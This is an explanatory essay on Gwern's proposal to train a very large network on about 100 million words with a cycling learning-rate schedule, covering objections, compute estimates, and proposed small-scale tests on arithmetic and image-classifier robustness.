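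On this view, ordinary training stops at the nearest good solution, which is a patchwork of memorised facts and shortcuts. Gwern proposes to move the network out of such solutions by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. A very large network should have more paths between solutions, so it is less likely to get stuck. The full version would have more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, and would learn from about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. It would remember few details and perform badly until late in training.

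This would explain why people have so many synapses, forget most of what they read and take so long to grow up. But Gwern designed the proposal to fit those facts, so they don't test it. Children also start with an inheritance that a random network lacks. Bees, with only about a billion synapses, learn a colour within a few visits, so learning a simple task from few examples doesn't require a huge network.

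The Chinchilla formula predicts that the plan will fail, since it gives a loss of 3.89 at any size. Gwern replies that a formula fitted to ordinary training doesn't apply to such a different method. This is fair, and the limited-data results give it some support, but those gains came from steady regularisation rather than sudden jumps between solutions. Patel and Han add the practical objection that a developer who filters text very strictly has to repeat what is left dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

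Computation is less of an obstacle than one might expect. One pass through 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters would take

6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² operations,

about half of what Magic used to match DeepSeek's model. A budget of 10²⁶ operations would pay for more than 1,200 passes. The harder problem is time, because each correction has to follow the last, and adding chips does little to speed up a long series of small steps. A failed run would also be hard to interpret, since Gwern expects poor results for most of the training. Someone who stopped too early would see the same thing as someone testing a wrong idea.

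Gwern therefore suggests starting with arithmetic, where language models have often relied on partial tricks. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, then train some small networks by the ordinary method and others by the new one. Those trained by the new method might do worse on average at first, so researchers would judge them by whether their errors on the hard problems fall faster with more training, and whether inspecting the networks reveals a real method of calculation.

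A second test uses small image classifiers, which can easily be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. Gwern argues that most theories of this weakness give no reason to expect that an unusual learning-rate schedule would fix it in a small network, so a large improvement would be hard to explain any other way. Success in either test would show that the training method can change how well a network generalises from the same examples. Showing that 100 million words are enough for language and reasoning would take a much larger experiment.
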